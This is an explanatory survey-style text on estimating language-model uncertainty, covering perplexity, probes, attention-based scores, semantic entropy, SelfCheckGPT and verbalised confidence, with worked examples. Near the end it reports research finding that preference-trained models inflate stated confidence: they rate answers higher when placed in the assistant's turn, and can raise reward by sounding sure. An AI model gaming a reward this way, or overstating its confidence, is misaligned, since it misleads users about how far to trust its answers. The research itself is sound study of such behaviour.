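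Length normalisation can hide a single doubtful token. If a 20-token answer has one token with a probability of 0.1 and 19 with a probability of 0.99, its perplexity is about 1.13, which makes it look more certain than "Dulce of Barcelona". Yet the doubtful token might be the only one that matters, such as a date. The answer's sequence probability of 0.08 does reflect the doubtful token, but an ordinary answer of several hundred tokens could score just as low.

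Both scores use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Token entropy* uses the whole distribution at each position, and a method then takes the mean or maximum over the positions. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, it is 2.65 nats. Perplexity is the same in both cases. If a service returns only the top few alternatives, the entropy can only be approximated, and the approximation is worst when the probability is widely spread.

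#### Giving important tokens more weight

In "Dulce of Barcelona", the least certain token is "of". The model might have been about to write "Dulce de Barcelona" or "Dulce, daughter of", so its doubt may concern the wording and not the person. MARS and TokenSAR, two methods that Kang and colleagues describe, correct for this by raising each token's probability to a power w before multiplying:

P̄(y | x) = Π p(y_l | x, y₁, …, y_l₋₁)^w_l

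MARS gives larger weights to tokens that directly help to answer the question, and TokenSAR gives them to tokens that matter most to the meaning. With invented weights of 0.6 for "Dulce", 0.05 for "of" and 0.35 for "Barcelona", the formula separates two cases that have the same perplexity:

| What the model is unsure about | Probabilities of "Dulce", "of", "Barcelona" | Perplexity | Weighted probability |
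|---|---|---|---|
| The connecting word | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| The person | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.61 |

MARS, TokenSAR and Contextualized Sequence Likelihood (CSL) all reweight tokens, so their results depend on the quality of the weights. MARS and TokenSAR are grey-box, but Kang and colleagues class CSL as white-box because it takes its weights from the model's attention.

*Claim-Conditioned Probability*, which Vashurin and colleagues include in their benchmark, handles wording differently. It replaces single tokens with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the claim still means the same. For example, replacing "Dulce" with "Urraca" would change the meaning, while replacing "of" with "de" would not.

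#### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is useful when the user supplies a text. It compares the probability of each token in two conditions, with the source and without it:

PMI = (1/L) Σ ln [p(y_l | y₁, …, y_l₋₁) / p(y_l | x, y₁, …, y_l₋₁)]

Suppose a model gives a date in a summary a probability of 0.9 with the source and 0.1 without it. The date's term is ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, which shows that the source made the date much more likely. If another date has a probability of 0.8 with or without the source, its term is 0, and the model may have relied on its training instead. The second date could still be true, so PMI is a better guide to faithfulness than to factuality.

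To calculate PMI, the user has to score the same answer again without the source. This is difficult on a service that returns probabilities only for the text it generates. A variant called *conditional PMI* makes the comparison only at positions where token entropy is above a threshold.

#### Training a model on the probabilities

The formulas above need no training, but LARS, another method in Kang and colleagues' survey, trains a small language model to produce a reliability score from the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. This model can learn which low probabilities matter, but it needs labelled examples. LARS is the only one of the survey's 11 grey-box methods that involves training, whereas 6 of the 13 white-box methods do.

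### Methods that read hidden states

Hidden states contain some information that token probabilities do not. Before the model calculates the probabilities, it normalises the final hidden state, which removes the vector's length. Liang and colleagues point out that two hidden states with the same direction but different lengths therefore give identical probabilities. The lost information is useful only if it is related to whether the answer is right.

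#### Distance from the training data

Density-based methods check whether a question resembles the examples on which the model was trained. They collect the hidden states of many training examples and calculate the mean, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how far the states spread in each direction. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new hidden state h is then:

MD(x) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

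The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. A state 2 units from the mean along the first dimension would have a distance of 2²/4 = 1. Along the second, the distance would be 2²/1 = 4, because the training examples are rarely that far from the mean in that direction.

The calculation takes little compute and can detect unfamiliar questions. According to *LM-Polygraph*, however, density-based methods capture only epistemic uncertainty and so miss questions that are familiar but ambiguous. Such a method would probably not flag the question about the first Harry Potter film, which is ambiguous because it doesn't name a country. *Hybrid uncertainty quantification* addresses this by combining the rankings from a density-based and an information-based method.

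Kang and colleagues mark the Mahalanobis distance as needing no training, while Vashurin and colleagues mark it as needing training data. Both are right, because the method has no classifier to train and needs no labels, but it does need examples to calculate the mean and covariance from. When a developer keeps its training data private, an outsider has to substitute other text, and the distance then measures how unusual a question is relative to that text.

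#### Probes trained to recognise errors

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1:

F(h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

For example, a total of 1.5 becomes 0.82. SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, uses a small neural network instead of this single step. They trained it on one layer's hidden states for true and false sentences about several topics, on the theory that those states encode whether the model treats a sentence as true.

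The main drawback is the need for labels, since someone has to know which sentences are true. The weights also depend on the model, because another model's hidden states have a different layout. Kang and colleagues add that supervised methods may not transfer well to new subjects, although labels from a given subject can make them more accurate on that subject.

HaloScope trains a classifier to detect hallucinations without hand-made labels. It starts with a mixture of true and hallucinated answers and finds the directions in which their hidden states vary most. It assumes that hallucinated answers vary more, so it provisionally labels answers that lie far along these directions as hallucinated. It then trains the classifier on these labels. If the main variation comes from something else, such as the topic, the labels will be wrong.

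*Feature-Gaps* is a more specialised method for questions about a supplied text. It measures three features in the hidden state: reliance on the text, understanding of the text, and honesty. It finds the direction for reliance by comparing hidden states from contrasting prompts, such as "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge". The final score adds up the three features with learned weights.

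#### Probes that predict semantic entropy

A *semantic entropy probe* uses a model's hidden state to predict how much the meanings of repeated answers would vary. To train it, researchers sample several answers to each question, calculate their semantic entropy, label it high or low, and teach the probe to predict that label. They don't need to check whether the answers are correct. After training, a user needs to run the model only once per question.

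Kang and colleagues' table lists this method as requiring multiple samples, but it needs them only during training. This matters for a busy service because training happens once, while users ask questions all day.

The probe also misses the errors that semantic entropy misses. If a model wrongly names Urraca every time it answers the question about Afonso II, semantic entropy is low, and an accurate probe will predict a low value. SAPLMA could in principle detect the error, because its labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model is consistent. Liang and colleagues call methods like this probe *surrogates*, because they use a measurement at one point in the computation to estimate uncertainty at another.

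#### The spread of hidden states across samples

INSIDE draws several answers to the same question and compares their hidden states instead of their words. From each of B answers, it takes the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. It then forms a covariance matrix from these states, adds a small constant α to its diagonal, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which show how much the states spread in separate directions:

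score = (1/B) Σ log λ_i

A higher score means more uncertainty. Suppose there are three answers, their centred hidden states all have length 1, and α is 0.001. If the states are identical, the eigenvalues are 3.001, 0.001 and 0.001, and the score is about −4.2. If the states are at right angles, all three eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0.

INSIDE needs no labels or training data, but it has to generate every extra answer in full. It also depends on the answers differing enough to compare. Liang and colleagues found that samples for multiple-choice questions had nearly identical hidden states, which left little spread to measure.

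### Methods that read attention

An attention head's weights show how much information it takes from each earlier token. *Lookback Lens* uses them to estimate whether a model is paying attention to the supplied text or mainly to its own output. For each head, it calculates:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

For each attention head, A(context) is the average attention weight on the input tokens, and A(new) is the average weight on the tokens generated so far. The ratio is A(context) divided by the sum of the two, so averages of 0.03 and 0.01 give a ratio of 0.75. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such ratios for each token. The method averages each ratio over a span of text, and a trained classifier uses these averages to predict whether the span is factual or hallucinated.

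This requires examples of spans with both labels. The method is best suited to summaries and questions about documents, where ignoring the source is a likely cause of error. When a question comes without a source, the only context is the question itself, so a high ratio is weak evidence that the answer is true.

RAUQ combines attention with token probabilities and needs no labels. It starts from the observation that doubt about one token should carry over to the next. The first token's confidence is its probability, and each later token's confidence is:

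c_i = α × p_i + (1 − α) × a_i × c_i₋₁

Here a_i is the attention weight from token i to the token before it, in a head that the method selects, and α is a setting. With the same probabilities as before (0.9, 0.5 and 0.8), α = 0.5 and every attention weight equal to 0.6, the confidence values are 0.9, 0.52 and 0.56. If the second token had a probability of 0.9 instead, the third token's confidence would rise to 0.62, even though its own probability had not changed. The method averages the negative logarithms of these values for each layer and takes the highest average among a chosen set of layers.

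Another method, UQAC, is for models that reason at length before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the mother was Urraca", the model will probably give the name a probability close to 1 in its final answer, even if the earlier steps were doubtful. UQAC follows attention weights back from the final answer to the most important tokens in the reasoning, and includes their probabilities in the score. Reading attention weights requires white-box access, which users of commercial reasoning models generally lack.

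### What each method needs

The table below summarises the requirements. The access levels come from Kang and colleagues, and "runs" means the number of times the model has to process or generate an answer after any training.

| Method | Access | Labels | Other data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token entropy | Grey-box | None | None | One |
| MARS, TokenSAR | Grey-box | None | None | One |
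| PMI | Grey-box | None | None | Two, with and without the source |
| LARS | Grey-box | Correct and incorrect answers | None | One |
| Mahalanobis distance | White-box | None | Training examples | One |
| SAPLMA | White-box | True and false sentences | None | One |
| Semantic entropy probe | White-box | High or low semantic entropy, calculated automatically | Questions to sample answers for | One |
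| Lookback Lens | White-box | Factual and hallucinated spans | Source texts | One |
| INSIDE | White-box | None | None | Several |
| RAUQ | White-box | None | None | One |

With better access, estimating uncertainty still takes work, but users can choose which kind. According to Liang and colleagues, the main trade-off in judging whether an answer is correct is that methods that compare meanings usually need repeated answers, while methods that read hidden states usually need labelled data. For a service with many users, labelling a few thousand examples once may take fewer resources than generating ten answers to every question. For someone with a few questions on an unusual subject, generating several answers to each is probably easier.

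### Methods from 2026

Several methods in Liang and colleagues' survey date from 2026, and some do not fit neatly into one category. SRE-UQ adjusts the token probabilities before it calculates semantic entropy, so it uses both probabilities and meanings. Self-Assessment groups sampled answers by meaning, uses the groups as the options in a multiple-choice question, and reads the probability the model gives each option. G-NLL is much simpler, since it scores the whole answer by its probability, without sampling or a trained component.

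Other new tools make hidden states easier to interpret. The *J-Lens*, by Gurnee and colleagues, converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into probabilities for tokens. The *R-Lens*, by Blank and colleagues, does the same but is designed to be more faithful in early layers. A researcher could use either to calculate token entropy before the model finishes processing a question. *U-space*, by Braun and colleagues, describes a hidden state using a set of directions that represent certainty.

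The J-Lens and R-Lens also show that the access a method needs is separate from the type of measurement it makes. Both need hidden states, so they require white-box access under either scheme. Liang and colleagues nevertheless group them with methods that read token probabilities, because both tools produce probabilities. Under the same rule, they group U-space with methods that read hidden states.

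## What can be learned from the text of repeated answers?

Users who receive only text from a model can estimate its uncertainty by comparing repeated answers to the same question. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes a procedure that most methods of this kind follow. A program draws several answers at random, measures how similar each pair is, and computes a score from the similarities.

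Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia five times and gets "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, ACT" (Australian Capital Territory), "Sydney" and "Sydney". The simplest scores compare exact strings. The answers contain four different strings, one of which occurs twice, so the entropy is 1.33 nats. The most common string is "Sydney", even though three of the five answers correctly name Canberra. LabelProb, a method in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, subtracts the share of the most common string from 1, which gives 0.6.

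### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Most methods compare meanings with a model that judges whether one statement *entails* another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Canberra" by itself does not state anything. A classifier much smaller than the language model then labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the classifier was correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

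The program goes through the answers in order and compares each with one member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. In the Australia example, this takes five comparisons instead of the ten needed to cover every pair. The shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. As Lin and colleagues point out, a classifier's judgements may not follow this rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

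Researchers group answers in different ways. Lin and colleagues merge two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, so they can merge a pair even when "neutral" is the most probable label. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a multilingual model to turn each answer into a vector and groups answers whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.75.

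*Jaccard similarity*, a measure that needs less computation, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of different words across both. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" score 1/2, but "It's Sydney" and "It's not Sydney" score 2/3 even though they contradict each other. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the choice of similarity measure generally mattered more than the choice among their main scores.

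### Semantic entropy with and without probabilities

Suppose the comparison puts the three Canberra answers in one group and the two Sydney answers in another. The groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy over meanings is:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67 nats

This is about half the entropy over strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this black-box method *discrete semantic entropy* in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

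Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses the probability that the model gives to each string. If these are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 for the three Canberra strings and 0.20 for "Sydney", counting the repeated string once, Canberra has a total of 0.40 and Sydney 0.20. Dividing both by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Vashurin and colleagues list the two versions as separate methods and classify the one with probabilities as white-box and the other as black-box. By Kang and colleagues' definitions, the version with probabilities needs only grey-box access. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly.

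The division by 0.60 matters because the model gives the remaining 0.40 to strings that did not appear in the sample. This division is based on the assumption that the unseen probability is split between the two cities in the same proportion as the rest. Farquhar and colleagues also correct each string's probability for length, so without the division the totals could exceed 1.

Papers use the name "semantic entropy" for several other formulas. Two recent benchmarks, *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026), each have their own version. The table applies the formulas to the same five answers:

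| Work | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Average of −ln p over the meanings, without dividing by the total | 1.26 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, white-box version | The same, but weighted by each meaning's share of the answers | 1.19 |
| *OpenHalDet* | Entropy after weighting every answer by its probability, so "Sydney" counts twice | 0.69 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, discrete version | Entropy of the shares | 0.67 |
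| Farquhar and colleagues, main version | Entropy of the probabilities after dividing by their total | 0.64 |
| *HalluScan* | Entropy of the shares, divided by the logarithm of the number of answers | 0.42 |

A threshold chosen for one formula will not work for another. Kuhn and colleagues' formula also gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. *OpenHalDet* switches to equal weights if the probabilities are missing, so its "semantic entropy" results can come from either the white-box or the black-box calculation.

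Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the original paper for introducing semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding", rederives it from the theory of classification, and calls it a measure of *aleatoric* uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but they say their method detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which most surveys would call epistemic. As the question about the princesses in *Frozen* showed, a single model's answers are not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty is being measured.

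### Scores that keep partial similarity

Lin and colleagues treat the similarity table as a network in which each answer is a point and each similarity is the strength of a connection. In the Australia example, suppose the similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. An answer's *degree* is the sum of its similarities to all five answers, including itself. The degrees are 3 for each Canberra answer and 2 for each Sydney answer, or 13 in total. The *degree score* is the average dissimilarity:

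1 − 13/25 = 0.48

Dividing each answer's degree by 5 gives a confidence of 0.6 for each Canberra answer and 0.4 for each Sydney answer. Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question, so it can't be used to choose between the answers.

Another score works like a count of meanings but can take values between whole numbers. If W is the similarity table and D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, the *normalised Laplacian* is:

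L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

The score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 2, the same as the number of groups. If the similarity between "Canberra, ACT" and each of the other two Canberra answers were only 0.5, counting groups would give either two or three, but the eigenvalue score would be 2.3.

A related score, *eccentricity*, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to give each answer a position and measures how far that position is from the centre. With the original similarities and two eigenvectors, the Canberra answers are 0.37 from the centre and the Sydney answers 0.55, so the Sydney answers get lower confidence. To turn such scores into probabilities of being correct, a developer has to calibrate them on answers already marked right or wrong.

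Semantic entropy is more sensitive to borderline cases because it puts every answer in exactly one group. A strict classifier might not treat "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" as equivalent, since the first does not mention the territory. The groups would then hold shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the entropy would rise from 0.67 to 1.05 nats. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a user asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the exact date, 1 October 1998, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

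Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, avoid this all-or-nothing choice. They build a matrix K of similarities, called a *kernel*, whose diagonal adds up to 1 and whose eigenvalues λ are never negative. The score is the *von Neumann entropy* of K, which treats those eigenvalues as probabilities:

−Σ λ ln λ

The simplest kernel for the Australia example is the similarity table divided by 5. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the kernel's non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and its entropy is 0.67, the same as discrete semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel can reproduce semantic entropy for any set of groups. If "Canberra, ACT" instead has a similarity of 0.5 to the other Canberra answers, the eigenvalues are about 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13, and the entropy is 0.98, which is between the values for two groups and three.

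Nikitin and colleagues use a *heat kernel*, which treats similarity as heat spreading through the network of answers for a chosen time. Answers with many strong links end up close together even if the direct link between them is weak. If the time is too long, every answer looks similar and the entropy falls towards zero. Nikitin and colleagues choose the time using simulated networks, so the method doesn't need labelled answers.

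### Checking one answer against the others

A user who has already received a long answer may want to know which sentences to doubt. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, draw 20 further answers and compare each sentence of the original with them. They test five ways to make the comparison:

| Version | How it checks a sentence |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample |
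| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers |
| n-gram | Counts words across the samples, and in its best form looks for the sentence's rarest word |
| Entailment | Averages the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence |

The prompt version counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average. If the original answer is "Canberra" and the samples are the five Australia answers, three support it and two do not, so the score is 0.4. An original answer of "Sydney" would get 0.6.

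The n-gram version needs much less computation, but its score can depend on unimportant words. It adds the original answer to the word counts. When the answer to check is "It's Canberra", the rarest word is "It's", which makes up 2 of the 9 words. When the answer is "Sydney", that word makes up 3 of 8, so the wrong answer looks more reliable than the right one. *SelfCheck-Eval* develops the n-gram idea by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings, although this would not help with "It's".

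Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. The prompt version matched human ratings best, but it takes a lot of computation, since checking a passage of about eight sentences against 20 samples requires about 160 checks. The entailment version matched the ratings almost as well and can run on a small classifier. These results may not hold for current models, because people judged 73% of GPT-3's sentences to be at least partly inaccurate.

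Long samples also tend to mention different facts. One sampled biography may describe a person's family and another their career. If a sample omits a fact, the prompt version counts that sample as not supporting the fact, so a true but minor detail can look invented. The entailment version measures only contradiction and ignores the classifier's "neutral" score, even though "neutral" is the label that fits an omission.

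Farquhar and colleagues handle long texts by asking about one fact at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answers each question three times, and they compute the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. Sampling-based methods can therefore score single claims, although Vashurin and colleagues write that they cannot. Their statement is true only of methods that compare whole texts. Scoring each claim separately requires many more calls to the model.

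*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides methods that compare answers into similarity-based and entropy-based ones. It puts SelfCheckGPT in the first group, and Lin and colleagues' scores and kernel language entropy in the second. The boundary is hard to defend, because Lin and colleagues' degree score averages similarities and involves no entropy. Vashurin and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all of Lin and colleagues' scores under "sample diversity".

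### Varying the question instead of the answer

Sampling reveals uncertainty only if the model's answers vary, so the scores above are useless at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding). Higher temperatures produce more variety but also more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

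Training can also make a model's answers less varied. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may give very similar answers even when they are uncertain, which makes semantic entropy misleadingly low. Fine-tuning a model for diversity, as the paper's title proposes, requires more access than users of commercial services usually have.

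*Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes *Self-Detection*, a method that varies the question while keeping the decoding greedy. For factual questions, the model writes about ten paraphrases and checks that they keep the original meaning. For arithmetic questions, a program changes people's names, and for multiple-choice questions it changes the order of the options. The model answers every version and groups the answers that agree, and the program computes the entropy over the groups.

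In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT calculated a restaurant's weekly income. It answered $240 when the owner was called Tom and $108 when the owner was called Kanan, but the correct answer was $180 in both cases. Repeating the question about Tom with greedy decoding would have produced $240 each time.

Self-Detection also measures how unusual the question's wording is, using the negative log-probability the model gives to the question. This part requires token probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues left it out for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The method therefore has a black-box and a white-box version, like semantic entropy. Rewording the question did not always work better than sampling. With Llama 2, agreement among ordinary samples was a better guide to wrong answers on both sets of factual questions.

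The paraphrases have to keep the question's meaning, unlike the clarifications in the method Liu and colleagues describe for detecting unclear questions. Disagreement among the answers to the paraphrases therefore suggests that the model's knowledge is unreliable.

None of these methods detects a mistake that the model repeats in every answer. Paraphrasing helps only if the new wording leads to a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the same word for almost the opposite, a confident wrong answer that persists however the question is worded.

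### Getting by with fewer answers

Generating the answers is usually the step that takes the most compute. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the extra compute for semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer. Comparing the answers takes less compute if the classifier is small. For multiple-choice questions, the paper groups answers by their letter, so no entailment model is needed.

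Even a few samples can help. Lin and colleagues got good results from three answers per question. In the SelfCheckGPT experiments, reducing the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered the prompt version's correlation with human ratings only from 78.3 to 76.5 (100 is perfect). But a small sample can miss uncertainty completely, because the estimated entropy is 0 when all the answers agree. If a model answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, the chance that all the answers agree is 28% with three samples, 9% with five and 0.6% with ten.

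Researchers have recently tried to correct for answers that the sample missed. *SENECA* (2026) estimates entropy from small samples using the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything not yet seen. Good and Turing's classic estimate of the missing mass is the share of samples that have occurred only once. In the Australia example, three of the five sampled strings occur once, so the estimated probability of unseen strings is 0.6. Both meanings occur more than once, so the estimate for unseen meanings is 0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a similar correction that estimates how many meanings are missing from the sample.

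*From Tokens to Semantics* gets more information from each answer by combining the groups of meanings with the token-level uncertainty of the answers already drawn. In one version, the number of groups determines which signal to use, and in another, a trained model combines the two. If all the answers are Sydney, low token probabilities could still reveal doubt, but the paper notes that errors made with consistent confidence remain hard to identify. The paper calls its signals "black-box" even though some need token probabilities.

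A program can also steer the model towards answers with different meanings, as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* proposes. This avoids sampling both "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which mean the same thing. But steering changes how often each answer occurs, so the program needs the model's probabilities to reweight the answers before it calculates the entropy.

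## What happens when the model is asked to judge its own answer?

Vashurin and colleagues use *reflexive* for methods that ask a model to assess its own answer. Other works use different names, which cover slightly different sets of methods. Kang and colleagues use *self-checking*, which includes asking a model to justify its answer or produce alternatives. Xia and colleagues use *verbalizing* for methods in which the model writes out its confidence, which excludes methods that read a probability. Geng and colleagues use *linguistic confidence*, which includes words of doubt that the model offers unprompted. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides its *verbalization-based* class into numbers and words.

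### Three ways to score one answer

Suppose a model answers that Afonso II's mother was Dulce of Barcelona. To calculate *P(True)*, a program sends the model a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". It then reads the probability that the model gives to (A). If this is 0.7, the confidence is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3.

A service that returns only text does not provide the model's probability of answering "True". The black-box version in LM-Polygraph therefore asks the model the true-or-false question several times and uses the share of "True" replies as the score. Ten replies give only a rough estimate. If the probability is 0.7, at least eight of the ten will be "True" 38% of the time. With greedy decoding, every reply would be the same, so the score would always be 0 or 1.

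*Verbalised confidence* is the number a model writes, such as "85%", when a user asks how confident it is in its answer. The user can ask for the number in the same turn as the answer, or in a second turn after seeing the answer.

| Method | What the program reads | Access | Confidence in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The probability of the option "True" | Token probabilities | 0.70 |
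| Black-box P(True) | The share of "True" in ten replies | Text | 0.80 |
| Verbalised confidence | The number in the reply | Text | 0.85 |

The first two methods estimate the same quantity, so their results should converge as the number of replies grows. Verbalised confidence won't necessarily converge with them, because a score such as "85" is text sampled from a distribution over possible numbers, and the model may answer "90" if asked again.

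Some methods ask the model to state its confidence in words, which a program then converts to probabilities. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and gives the model a probability range for each. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared two conversion methods. One used the probabilities that 123 people had assigned to such phrases in a survey. The other used the model's own record, so "likely" meant the share of its earlier "likely" answers that were correct. On science exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.148 with the first method and 0.028 with the second. Much of the apparent miscalibration therefore came from the conversion, although the second method needs answers already marked right or wrong.

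### The first experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematics problems and programming. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration considerably. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

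Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they know the answer, called *P(IK)* for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the training target. Unlike P(True), P(IK) is assigned to a question rather than to a particular answer. In one odd case, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picked numbers at random, it would be right about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) would be high even if it didn't know which numbers are composite.

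Verbalised confidence also dates from 2022, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to mathematics questions. Tian and colleagues showed that later models could do this without special training. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on general trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives ChatGPT's calibration error, where lower is better.

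| Source of the confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Black-box P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated number, one turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated number, one turn, with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Stated number, two turns | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated number, two turns, after written reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

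Tian and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence is often better calibrated than its own probabilities. However, they estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers, because many services did not return them. The comparison is therefore between stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers.

The wording of the request mattered as much as the choice of method. Asking for the number in a separate turn nearly doubled the error on TriviaQA, while asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, greatly reduced the error on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

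Better calibration did not always help find mistakes. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers are when a program discards the least confident ones. On TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses instead of one reduced this measure from 0.545 to 0.455, even though it nearly halved the calibration error. The extra guesses lowered the confidence scores overall without making them a better guide to which answers were right.

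### Why models overstate their confidence

More recent studies look for the source of overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They first measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave the four options. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the original models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, raised the tuned models' error to 0.22.

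They then asked the tuned models to rate possible answers, placing the same answer either in the assistant's message or in the user's. The models rated an answer higher when it was in the assistant's message, a tendency Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call *ownership bias*. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models, and for stated percentages it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and less than 2 for the larger Llama model.

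The models had not necessarily chosen the answers they were rating, because the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn. Three out of four were therefore wrong. This suggests that the bias depends on where the chat format places an answer, regardless of who wrote it. A program can easily reduce the bias by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for a rating. On average, this lowered the calibration error by 0.10 for P(True) and by 0.26 for the word scale.

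*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components in instruction-tuned models. These components raise the model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Changing only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration, but stronger changes began to disrupt other useful computation.

One likely cause of overconfidence is training on human preferences. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Leng and colleagues, who found that standard reward models favour answers with high stated confidence. A language model trained this way can raise its score by sounding sure.

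The confidence a small model states in its own answer can carry almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a user simply asks for a percentage.

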